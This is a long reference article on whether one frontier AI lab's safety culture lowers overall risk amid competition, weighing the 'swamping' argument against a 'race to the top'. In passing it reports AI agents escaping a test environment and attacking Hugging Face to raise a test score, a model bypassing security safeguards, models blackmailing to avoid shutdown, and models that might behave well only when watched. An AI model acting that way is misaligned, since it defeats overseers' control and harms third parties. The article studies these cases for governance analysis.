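# Whether one frontier lab's safety culture matters when competitors set the pace

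## What it would mean for one lab's safety culture to matter

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Only a handful exist, and some present themselves as more careful than the rest about the dangers of what they build, which range from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to people losing control of the systems altogether. Whether one company's care lowers the danger for everybody is contested in AI governance. Some think competitors will do whatever a cautious company declines to do. Others think its example makes competitors more careful, or that a safety-minded company at the front mostly speeds up the whole field.

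On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the start moved from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Nothing obliged Anthropic to wait, or OpenAI, Google or anyone else to wait with it, which raises the question of whether the delay made anyone safer.

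The delay by itself probably bought little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate covers only time, and leaves out any effect of six more weeks of security and alignment work on the model itself, or of the announcement on other companies or lawmakers.

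### The labs and the distance between them

Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counted four top companies in September 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose AI research arm, Google DeepMind, makes the Gemini models) and Elon Musk's xAI. Other developers trail them and publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

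Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The gap may be smaller than that. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 93 days, and Amazon's downloadable model, Ergo, trailed them by 177. These figures compare released models, so they miss whatever the companies keep in-house. Still, if a lab held a model back for a year, several others would probably release something comparable in that time.

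### Culture, policy and law

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert body that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its summary of the review that followed the Chernobyl reactor explosion. People in the industry adopted the term without agreeing on what it meant. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and the individuals in them which ensure that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance".

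The group wanted a definition that covered structures as well as attitudes and that an outsider could check. Nobody can inspect an attitude directly, so the group looked for visible signs and drew up a long set of questions for organisations to ask about themselves. It did this because it expected every operator to read a general description of safety culture and answer, "But this is what we do already". AI companies seem at least as likely to give that answer. One of the signs applies to AI almost unchanged. An operator with a good safety culture makes it plain to its staff that safety comes before production targets and project schedules when they conflict.

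For an AI lab, safety culture means the shared priorities and habits that decide how the organisation treats risk when no rule dictates the choice. A company can have plenty of written policy and little safety culture, or the reverse. The advisory group held that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein (2014), in a draft for an IAEA meeting, gave the example of doctors washing their hands. Rules and persuasion programmes had not raised the rate far enough. Then somebody sincerely asked groups of doctors why they did not do it. The doctors talked about inconvenience and lost time, and one result was the easy-to-use dispensers now found throughout hospitals.

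OpenAI published a written safety policy in December 2023. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). This is one departing manager's judgement, and OpenAI's leaders would dispute it, but the existence of the policy does not refute it.

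OpenAI's document is a frontier safety framework, a type of document that most of the leading companies now have. In such a framework, a lab names the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon, or automating AI research. It describes the tests that would reveal them and ties each level of capability to safeguards it intends to have in place before going further. Precautions are meant to grow with capability, so that a lab need not treat a weak model as if it were dangerous. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Weeks before the November delay, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.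 However, the lab writes the thresholds, can revise them, and usually interprets the test results too. When a result is ambiguous and a release date is near, how well the framework works depends largely on how much the people applying it want it to work.

Unlike culture or policy, law binds competitors at the same time, and somebody outside the company enforces it. The nuclear advisory group put legislation at the top of its scheme, above company policy, managers and individual staff, and assumed a regulator with the money and powers to do its job. AI labs are subject to much less law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the states have led regulation so far in the United States, and that Amodei was still asking Congress for a federal statute.

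Even a good law would leave many decisions to a lab's employees. In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, employees had to decide which tests to run on a model whose abilities nobody yet knew, how closely to watch it, how to respond when they found models working together to get out, and how long to wait before restarting work with the problem only partly fixed. A rule could have covered some of these decisions in advance, but it is hard to see how one could have covered all of them.

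### A safer model or a safer world

A lab's safety culture could matter in two ways. It might make that lab's own models safer, so that they resist misuse better or are less likely to act against their makers' wishes. Or it might lower the total risk from AI, whoever builds it. People often confuse the two, but the first can happen without the second. Suppose Anthropic's six weeks go well and its next model is better aligned and harder to steal. If a competitor meanwhile releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a person planning a cyberattack will use the competitor's.

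The total counts for more because the worst risks are shared. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that escapes human control, would harm the careful lab's customers, staff and shareholders along with everybody else, whichever company's model caused it. Every lab therefore has a stake in how its rivals behave. Felstead argues that cooperation between labs would give each a greater stake in the others' commitment to safety.

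An example with invented numbers shows how limited a single lab's effect can be. Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If one lab makes its models perfectly safe and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If all four labs instead halve their risk, it falls further, to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. One lab's safety makes even less difference if the labs would all fail together, for example because they share a flawed training method. The total risk is then 10%, and fixing one lab leaves it at 10% because the other three would still fail.

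All of this assumes that the careful lab has no influence on the others. Most of the real disagreement is about that assumption.

### An accounting in five parts

Keeping the claims apart takes some kind of ledger. The one below is this reference's own device, and none of the people whose arguments go into it uses it. A lab's counterfactual effect is the difference between total risk with the lab as it is and total risk in some alternative world, in which the lab behaved like its rivals or never existed. Measured in points of risk removed, so that a plus sign means a safer world, it is the sum of the first four items here, less the fifth:

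1. The risk of its own models, compared with the models that would otherwise do the same work. Security against theft belongs here. So does protection: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.
2. The change in rivals' pace when the lab holds something back. Rivals might slow down as well, take no notice, or pick up its customers and go faster.
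3. The spread of its practices to other labs, through published research, hiring, or customers who start to ask for the same thing.
4. Its influence on law, through lobbying and testimony, and by showing that a requirement is workable.
5. Less any acceleration of the race that the lab causes by taking part in it: stronger models for rivals to match, more investment, more talented people working at the frontier.

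Rivals' pace covers how competitors respond to a lab's restraint, while the similar category of acceleration covers the effect of the lab's progress. Timing matters when assessing either. OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in 2026, but Lotz places that delay in September, after an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. Because OpenAI's delay came before Anthropic's and had a separate cause, it doesn't count under rivals' pace as a response to Anthropic's delay.

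The same action can also both spread better safety practice and accelerate the field. Amodei accepts that a leading company pulls others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic on the same grounds, arguing that its example induces others to race towards both better safety practice and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practice seems to him badly inadequate.

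Here are three imaginary labs with invented, round numbers. Each number shows how many points of total risk the lab removed (plus) or added (minus), compared with a world in which the lab never existed.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| Rivals' pace | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Spread of practices | +5 | +1 | +2 |
| Influence on law | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| Acceleration (subtracted) | −4 | −2 | −12 |
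| Total | +6 | 0 | −3 |

Lab A's models are only slightly safer than its competitors', but other companies copy its tests and its evidence helps pass a law. Lab B builds safer models and holds one back, but the gain disappears as rivals hire its staff, sign up its customers and speed up. Lab C has the safest models but leaves the world worse off, because each release makes its competitors rush to catch up. If Lab C caused 6 points of acceleration instead of 12, its total would be +3 and it would do more good than harm. Two people could therefore agree about how Lab C behaves and how safe its models are, and still disagree about whether its overall effect is good.

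Acceleration is also the hardest entry to fill in, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That speed counts as acceleration only to the extent that it advanced the frontier sooner than other labs would have, or made those labs move faster. The finding does not show whether either happened. Adding up the entries is also a simplification, because they interact. For example, a strict law that bound every lab would leave less for voluntary imitation to add.

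The choice of alternative world can matter as much as any entry. Amodei claims that a company run on Anthropic's principles could make the overall risk from AI lower than if no such company existed. A claim about safety culture is narrower, because it compares the lab with an otherwise identical lab that has its rivals' habits. Most of the acceleration then drops out, since that other lab would have raced too. If only 2 of Lab C's 12 points for acceleration remain and the other entries stay the same, its total rises from −3 to +7. Lab C's safety culture can therefore do good even though its existence does harm.

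Even under this comparison, a safety culture causes some acceleration, because caution attracts people. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. If a number of them would otherwise have stayed out of frontier work altogether, the culture has added people to the race, which counts against it.

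## The view that competition cancels out one lab's caution

A lab could have an excellent safety culture and still change very little if its competitors undo whatever it does. Two researchers who left Anthropic in 2026 hold versions of this view, and Anthropic holds one too, with an important difference. It might be called the swamping argument, because on this view the behaviour of the rest of the industry swamps that of any one company.

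1. The rewards of moving fast go mostly to the lab that moves fast, while everyone shares the risk.
2. A lab that slows down by itself loses customers, staff, money and influence to labs that don't.
3. Whatever a cautious lab withholds, another lab soon supplies. (This is replaceability.)
4. Total risk therefore depends on the least careful lab that can keep up with the frontier.
5. So one lab's caution changes little, and only a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every frontier lab at once, would help.

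### Why a lab that fears catastrophe might still race

Competition can lead chief executives to risk a catastrophe that would kill them too. In an invented example, four evenly matched labs each have a 25% chance of being first to some very valuable capability, and any of them can skip a round of safety testing. Skipping it raises that lab's chance of being first by 9 percentage points, lowers each rival's by 3, and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 1. The lab's leaders are better off skipping it unless they think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad for them as losing the race. The other three labs face the same choice. If all four skip the testing, each still has a 25% chance of being first, but the chance of a catastrophe has risen by 4 points.

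The argument for a common rule is that all four would have done better if none had been able to skip the test. Without such a rule, each lab takes the danger from its rivals as given and considers only the small amount it adds, which then becomes part of the danger the others take as given in their next decisions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had.

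Labs that mistrust one another have a further reason to hurry, since any of them can conclude that it is the responsible one and should lead. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander opposes a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He wants a global pause above all, but if that proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment most seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they have time to spend on safety. Vitalik Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the plan he hears, in openly domineering form, from some technology entrepreneurs: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first.

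Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, thinks that even companies with well-meaning leaders must do what the others do or "they're going to disappear" (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). This is too strong a claim about delaying a release, but it is more convincing about slowing development. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public, saying that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. By late May, Quartz reported, the company had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Holding a model back can advertise how powerful it is, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* described sceptics who read such announcements as business strategy. A lab that stopped training new models would have much less to show investors.

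### Who makes the argument

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, although he saw a clear difference between their cultures. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, "but they are locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. By his account, two different cultures had led to much the same conduct. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The thread gives no example of a corner that Anthropic cut, so it is better evidence of the mood inside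 the company than of any particular decision.

About two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

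In an open letter to researchers that October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio argued that safety efforts at the companies "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that any company or country has to get there first. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, so he didn't rely on a common rule alone. He wanted staff to move to organisations outside the race, and he was partly recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

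Lab employees had made a version of this argument together in July. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text of their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures at the time of writing. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI put the reasoning more bluntly: "Since no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, to survive we must coordinate".

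Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. xAI was missing, which matters if the total risk depends on whichever lab holds out. If the labs are in a trap, one would expect them to ask for a limit on everybody while going as fast as they can in the meantime, which is roughly what they have done. This is only weak evidence of a trap, though, because a company gives up almost nothing by asking for tools.

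Anthropic set out its position on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. The report is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. One lab could pause immediately, they wrote, but this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which lab leads without starting the wider deliberation they think the world lacks. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

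Anthropic accepts only half of the swamping argument. If labs were interchangeable, it wouldn't matter which one led, so a lab that worries about losing the lead to somebody worse must think the leader's conduct makes a difference. Alexander's position is similar. This view is consistent, but it implies that one lab's safety culture matters a good deal and that pausing alone is a mistake because it would waste that culture. Someone who accepts the whole argument must conclude that a lab changes nothing by continuing, since it would change nothing by stopping, and it is then hard to say what the lab is doing wrong. Coxon avoids this problem by rejecting the premise that stopping changes nothing. He treats "it's happening anyway" as an excuse for keeping one's head down, and he is optimistic that the American labs could agree on a pace.

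A common rule would have its own difficulties. Favaro and Clark think that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would adjudicate. Each lab would have to check that the others had stopped, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Companies that agreed to hold back would currently risk antitrust liability, as Benton points out. The swamping argument also applies to a rule in one country. An American law that held American labs back for much longer than their lead of about three months over the best Chinese model would leave the outcome to developers it does not bind, unless other governments adopted something similar.

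### What three months of restraint can buy

The effect of a rival catching up depends on how soon the replacement arrives, how closely it resembles the original, and what people do before then.

Suppose a lab builds a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. It keeps the model from the public and offers it to the people who maintain that software, who fix 2,000 flaws a month. Three months later, a rival releases an equally capable model to the public. By then 4,000 flaws are left, and the maintainers need another two months to fix them. If the first lab had released its model at once, attackers would have started with all 10,000 flaws, and the maintainers would have needed five months to fix them.

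A rough measure of the danger is the number of open flaws multiplied by the time attackers have to exploit them. With immediate release, 10,000 flaws fall steadily to zero over five months, which comes to 25,000 flaw-months. With the delay, 4,000 flaws fall to zero over two months, which comes to 4,000. The first lab's restraint removed 84% of the exposure, even though the rival matched the model exactly and showed no restraint at all. Had the rival needed only one month, the figure would have been 36%. It would have been zero if nobody had used the time, since attackers would have found the same 10,000 flaws three months later. (The example leaves out the possibility that a public release would have put more people to work on repairs.)

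Something like this happened when Anthropic restricted Mythos. Under Project Glasswing, the model found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software in its first weeks, according to Anthropic's June report. By then, the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported at the end of July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had triggered the restrictions on Mythos. That was less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. How useful the delay was depends on how many of the flaws people had fixed by then.

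A competitor's model is seldom an exact replacement either. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this to the copies. Two models with equal test scores can therefore pose quite different dangers, and the world loses less when a lab is replaced by a careful competitor than by a careless one.

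The value of a delay also changes with time. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think that slowing down was pointless and that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have changed nothing. The commenter now thinks six extra months "might decide how this goes", because AI agents have sped up the best alignment researchers so much.

Stopping training is a harder case than withholding a finished model, because a lab that only withholds a model keeps its place at the frontier. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, argues that safety measures take money and time that only a lab with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everybody would take more risks. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that this is an argument against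 pausing permanently. A lab could stop training, move the staff concerned to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody followed, losing only the time it had paused. Irving admits that such a plan is awkward for a company, which would have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding. Still, a pause that ends when it fails would set a lab back much less than a permanent one, and it can draw a response from rivals that the lab would not get without pausing.

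### Replacing a person

Lab employees face a smaller version of the same choice. Benton describes safety researchers who feel they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their place, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Here too, replacement is slower and less exact than it would have to be for the argument to hold. In another made-up example, if a researcher leaves, the post stays empty for three months and the successor is 90% as productive, the lab loses 3.9 months of work in the first year, about a third of it. After that the loss is a tenth, and the researcher who left can do something useful elsewhere. Benton, for example, was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems.

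Resignations can also change a lab's culture. If the most cautious employees leave first, those who remain will on average be more willing to sign off on a doubtful test result. Alexander's fallback plan depends on the careful companies having the best alignment teams they can get, and he opposes asking everybody with safety concerns to quit. Bengio's letter asks for nearly that. Someone whose job is mostly to make models more capable is in a different position, since any progress the lab loses without them slows the race a little.

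In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it obvious that people who quit major labs while raising the alarm have an effect. Coxon's case supports this. He left two months before his Anthropic equity vested, and Antonin put the views of his resignation post at more than 115 million and described lawmakers suddenly calling for regulation. Anthropic could hire another pretraining researcher, but that would not undo the public and political reaction. Because the effect came through politics, it is consistent with the swamping argument that a common rule is what counts. The effect may also shrink with repetition, since a hundredth resignation would probably not attract the same attention.

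A lab can replace one researcher, but it would have great trouble replacing a tenth of its staff at once. Roughly that share of Anthropic's employees signed the July statement. They were making a request to the government and did not threaten to leave, so nobody knows how many would.

### Where the least careful lab matters most

The claim that total risk depends on the least careful lab is most plausible for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. If one company's model refuses only 10% of requests for help with a cyberattack, it makes little difference whether the other companies' models refuse 99% or 99.9%. Even then, the claim holds only if the weakly guarded model is capable enough to help with the attack. If the careful labs are several months ahead, the most capable models have strong safeguards, and defenders can use them before attackers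 get anything comparable.

Loss of control works differently, because an AI system can escape from the lab that builds it without being released. When OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. Keeping the model from customers would not have prevented this, but better containment at OpenAI might have, whatever standards its competitors kept.

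For this kind of risk, the lab with the most capable model probably matters more than the one with the worst habits. If the leader has a 20% chance of losing control disastrously over some period, and three weaker followers have a 5% chance each, all independent, the chance that at least one lab does so is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 31%. Halving the leader's risk lowers the total to about 23%, while making one follower perfectly safe lowers it only to about 28%. But the followers will not stay weaker for long. Once they have models as capable as the leader's and worse habits than it had, their risk may be higher than the leader's ever was, unless they have copied better methods by then or a law has required them to adopt some.

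## The view that a careful lab at the frontier raises standards for all

A careful leader may be able to influence whether the followers that catch up with it have better or worse habits than its own. Dario Amodei's case for Anthropic rests on that possibility. He calls it the race to the top, and Fortune (2025) reported him contrasting it with a race to the bottom, in which companies compete to release products as fast as they can without minding the risks. In his essay of November 2026, Amodei explained that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and then "using market-like forces to induce them in the rest of the industry", not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

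Unlike the plan Buterin objected to, which works only if the good guys get there first, setting an example might do some good even from third place. Some people doubt that this is Anthropic's plan. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it means to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research and then press on. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

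Amodei acknowledges the pressures behind the swamping argument, calling the commercial race to the bottom "very real," but he thinks the race to the top can counteract it. In the earlier example of four evenly matched labs, a lab's leaders would skip a round of tests unless they thought a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as losing the race. Now suppose that skipping the tests also drives away recruits and customers, so that it raises the lab's chance of being first by only 2 percentage points instead of 9. The leaders would then skip the tests only if they thought a catastrophe less than twice as bad as losing, and few people would think that of a catastrophe that might kill them.

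### How one lab's example would reach the others

The simplest route is publication. Once Anthropic publishes a safety method, any competitor can use it. Fortune gives the examples of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and constitutional AI, in which a lab trains a model to follow a written set of principles.

Some methods can spread this way without any pressure on rivals to adopt them, because a model that behaves well is also a better product. A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If that is right, rivals would have developed some of what they copy from Anthropic anyway, and its example deserves less credit. Other safeguards only lose a company money. A strict filter on biology questions may stop a would-be terrorist,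 but it also turns away some legitimate researchers, who can take their business to a competitor. Publishing the filter's design shows rivals how to build one but gives them no reason to do so.

Recruitment can give rivals a reason to adopt a careful lab's practices. Amodei describes the process with an unnamed practice X, which could be, for example, giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as Amodei (2026) promised Anthropic would do in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Suppose a researcher has offers from Anthropic and two rivals, and chooses Anthropic partly because of X. When the researcher accepts, Amodei asks them to tell both rivals that X was the reason. One such message may have little effect, but once a few recruits have sent it, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". If they adopt it, X no longer wins recruits for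 Anthropic, which then needs a new practice to attract people.

How far rivals go in adopting a safety practice probably depends on what it costs them. In an invented case, a company loses eight researchers a year because it lacks the practice, and replacing each one costs $5 million in higher pay and lost time. Adopting the practice is worth up to $40 million a year to the company, so it would let evaluators in for $10 million but wouldn't delay a release worth $1 billion. Job candidates also have to be able to see the practice. Outsiders can tell whether a company publishes risk reports, but they can't easily tell how its managers treat an ambiguous test result the week before a release, which is closer to what safety culture means.

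Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts that all of the messages are sincere. People who want a job at Anthropic know it looks for cultural fit, so they may cite X to please it, and the rival then overestimates how much recruits care. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A larger problem is that Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and his account of the recruits names no practice and no company that changed. It is some evidence that rivals become interested in X, but much weaker evidence that they adopt it.

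A careful lab's success in recruiting could also weaken safety at its rivals. If everyone who cares about safety goes to Anthropic, rivals lose the employees who would have argued for it from the inside, and the people who still apply to them don't mind its absence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* in November 2025, when he moved from a large grant-making organisation to the company. He took seriously the worry that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's safety talent, and that some of those people might do more good in governments, non-profits or other companies. He went anyway because he thought his own work, on the document that describes how Claude should behave, would have more effect there.

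Amodei says customers and the media sometimes create a similar pressure. A bank that chose Claude for its security can ask a rival's sales staff why they don't offer the same security. This claim is smaller than the one about recruits, and a customer who cares mostly about price will not ask about security.

Public analysis of risk can raise standards even if rivals have no wish to follow the lab's example. When a lab publishes a detailed account of what could go wrong with its model, lawmakers, journalists and independent researchers learn which questions to ask, and they can put the same questions to labs that have published nothing. Amodei expects this to improve society's oversight, but it will do so only to the extent that the lab is candid about findings that embarrass it.

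He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand and writes that people underestimate them because they are decentralised and often implicit. For the same reason, they are hard to measure, and a chief executive could just as easily overestimate them.

### The pull of a leader

A careful leading company would have the stronger pull that Amodei describes because it shows, as he put it in September, that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially. When a trailing lab is careful, its rivals can suppose that care is the reason it trails. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critic's account from 2025, gives another motive for staying at the front, which is to have "a seat at the table" when governments work out AI policy.

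Amodei accepts that leading speeds up AI development, so the extra influence a lab gains by leading has to make up for that acceleration. In October 2026 he replied to a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when his company is at the frontier (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that these forces still work for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

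The two statements are compatible, since a company can be at the frontier without leading it. But Mowshowitz concludes from the footnote, awkwardly for Anthropic, that it could race to the top from second place, or from a tie for first. Calvin's list included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that better. Nobody has measured how much influence a lab would lose by following a month or two behind, so the case for leading rests largely on Amodei's experience.

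### Benefits that need no imitators

Even if no rival copied a careful lab, its models would do part of the world's AI work, and its customers would otherwise use a rival's models. In a hypothetical case, businesses run 10 million AI agents, 4 million of them from the careful lab. Its agents cause 5 serious accidents per million each year and the rivals' agents cause 10, for a total of 80 accidents a year. If the careful lab closed and its customers switched to the rivals, the total would be 100. Replaceability counts in the lab's favour here, because less safe products would replace its own.

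The argument depends on the careful lab's models being safer, which has to be measured. In CA23's view, Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday use. The argument is also much stronger for accidents than for deliberate misuse, because a criminal will choose one of the other 6 million agents.

Carlsmith makes a different argument, based on what people inside a frontier lab are unusually well placed to do, such as studying the most advanced models and publishing the results, demonstrating frightening behaviour to the public, and moving a large effort into automated alignment research at the right moment. Only the lab itself can take that last step, though outsiders can recommend it. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do such things, and that their value outweighs its part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines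 it without Anthropic. He adds that this comparison also requires imagining what all its staff would be doing instead, and that he is less sure of the conclusion than he would like to be.

Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with what people know today. But he still thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, so the argument for working at Anthropic would hold even if the company's existence turned out to be a mistake.

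Carlsmith is wary, though, of any account in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. Insiders probably have the most influence over choices that cost the company little, or that require judgement because the evidence is unclear. They have much less influence over whether the company drops out of the race. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

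### Whether careful work with known methods is enough

A careful lab can apply and spread what it knows how to do, but that helps much less if nobody knows how to do what is needed. Mowshowitz calls the belief behind Amodei's strategy the "operational excellence theory of alignment", which holds that a company can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level by doing its work extremely well and being moderately cautious. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. In his October essay, he wrote that if the main requirements are operational excellence and caring about safety, the job seems doable for Anthropic, though it has some operations to fix. He added that if the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

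Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of four careless labs has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If known safety methods work, care cuts each lab's risk to 2%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 59% to 8% once all four labs are careful. If known methods mostly fail on systems smarter than people, care might cut each lab's risk only to 18%. The total would then fall only from 59% to 55% even if all four labs were careful, and speeding up the race slightly could add more risk than their care removes.

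Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described optimistic scenarios in which existing techniques are enough, intermediate ones that need much more work, and pessimistic ones in which nobody can solve the safety problem. It did not assign a probability to any of them. Anthropic's senior researchers still differ in which scenarios they emphasize.

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, made the case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved*. He was getting nervous in early 2025, when several companies' new models lied or cheated in tests and most would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Anthropic then trained its models against such behaviour with a modest amount of extra data, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate in its tests was essentially zero. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Leike's main lesson was that simple interventions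 are very effective. But he also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what the models produced, and he called aligning a superintelligence an unsolved problem.

His colleague Evan Hubinger gave that problem more weight in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025. Hubinger used a scale from Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. At the steam-engine level, researchers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, and Hubinger expected them to manage that. He thought it still very possible that alignment was as hard as the Apollo programme. Success so far did little to rule this out, because the conditions that would make alignment hard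 had not yet arrived.

One of those conditions is that people can't follow a model's work well enough to tell good behaviour from bad and correct it. Another is heavy training on long tasks such as running a business, which reward an AI for gathering resources and influence. An AI that developed its own goals this way would have a reason to behave well while its makers were watching, so they would see nothing to correct in training. At the start of 2024 Hubinger put the chance of this second danger proving catastrophic at 20 to 25%, and nearly two years later it still worried him most. Models have since moved towards both conditions. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

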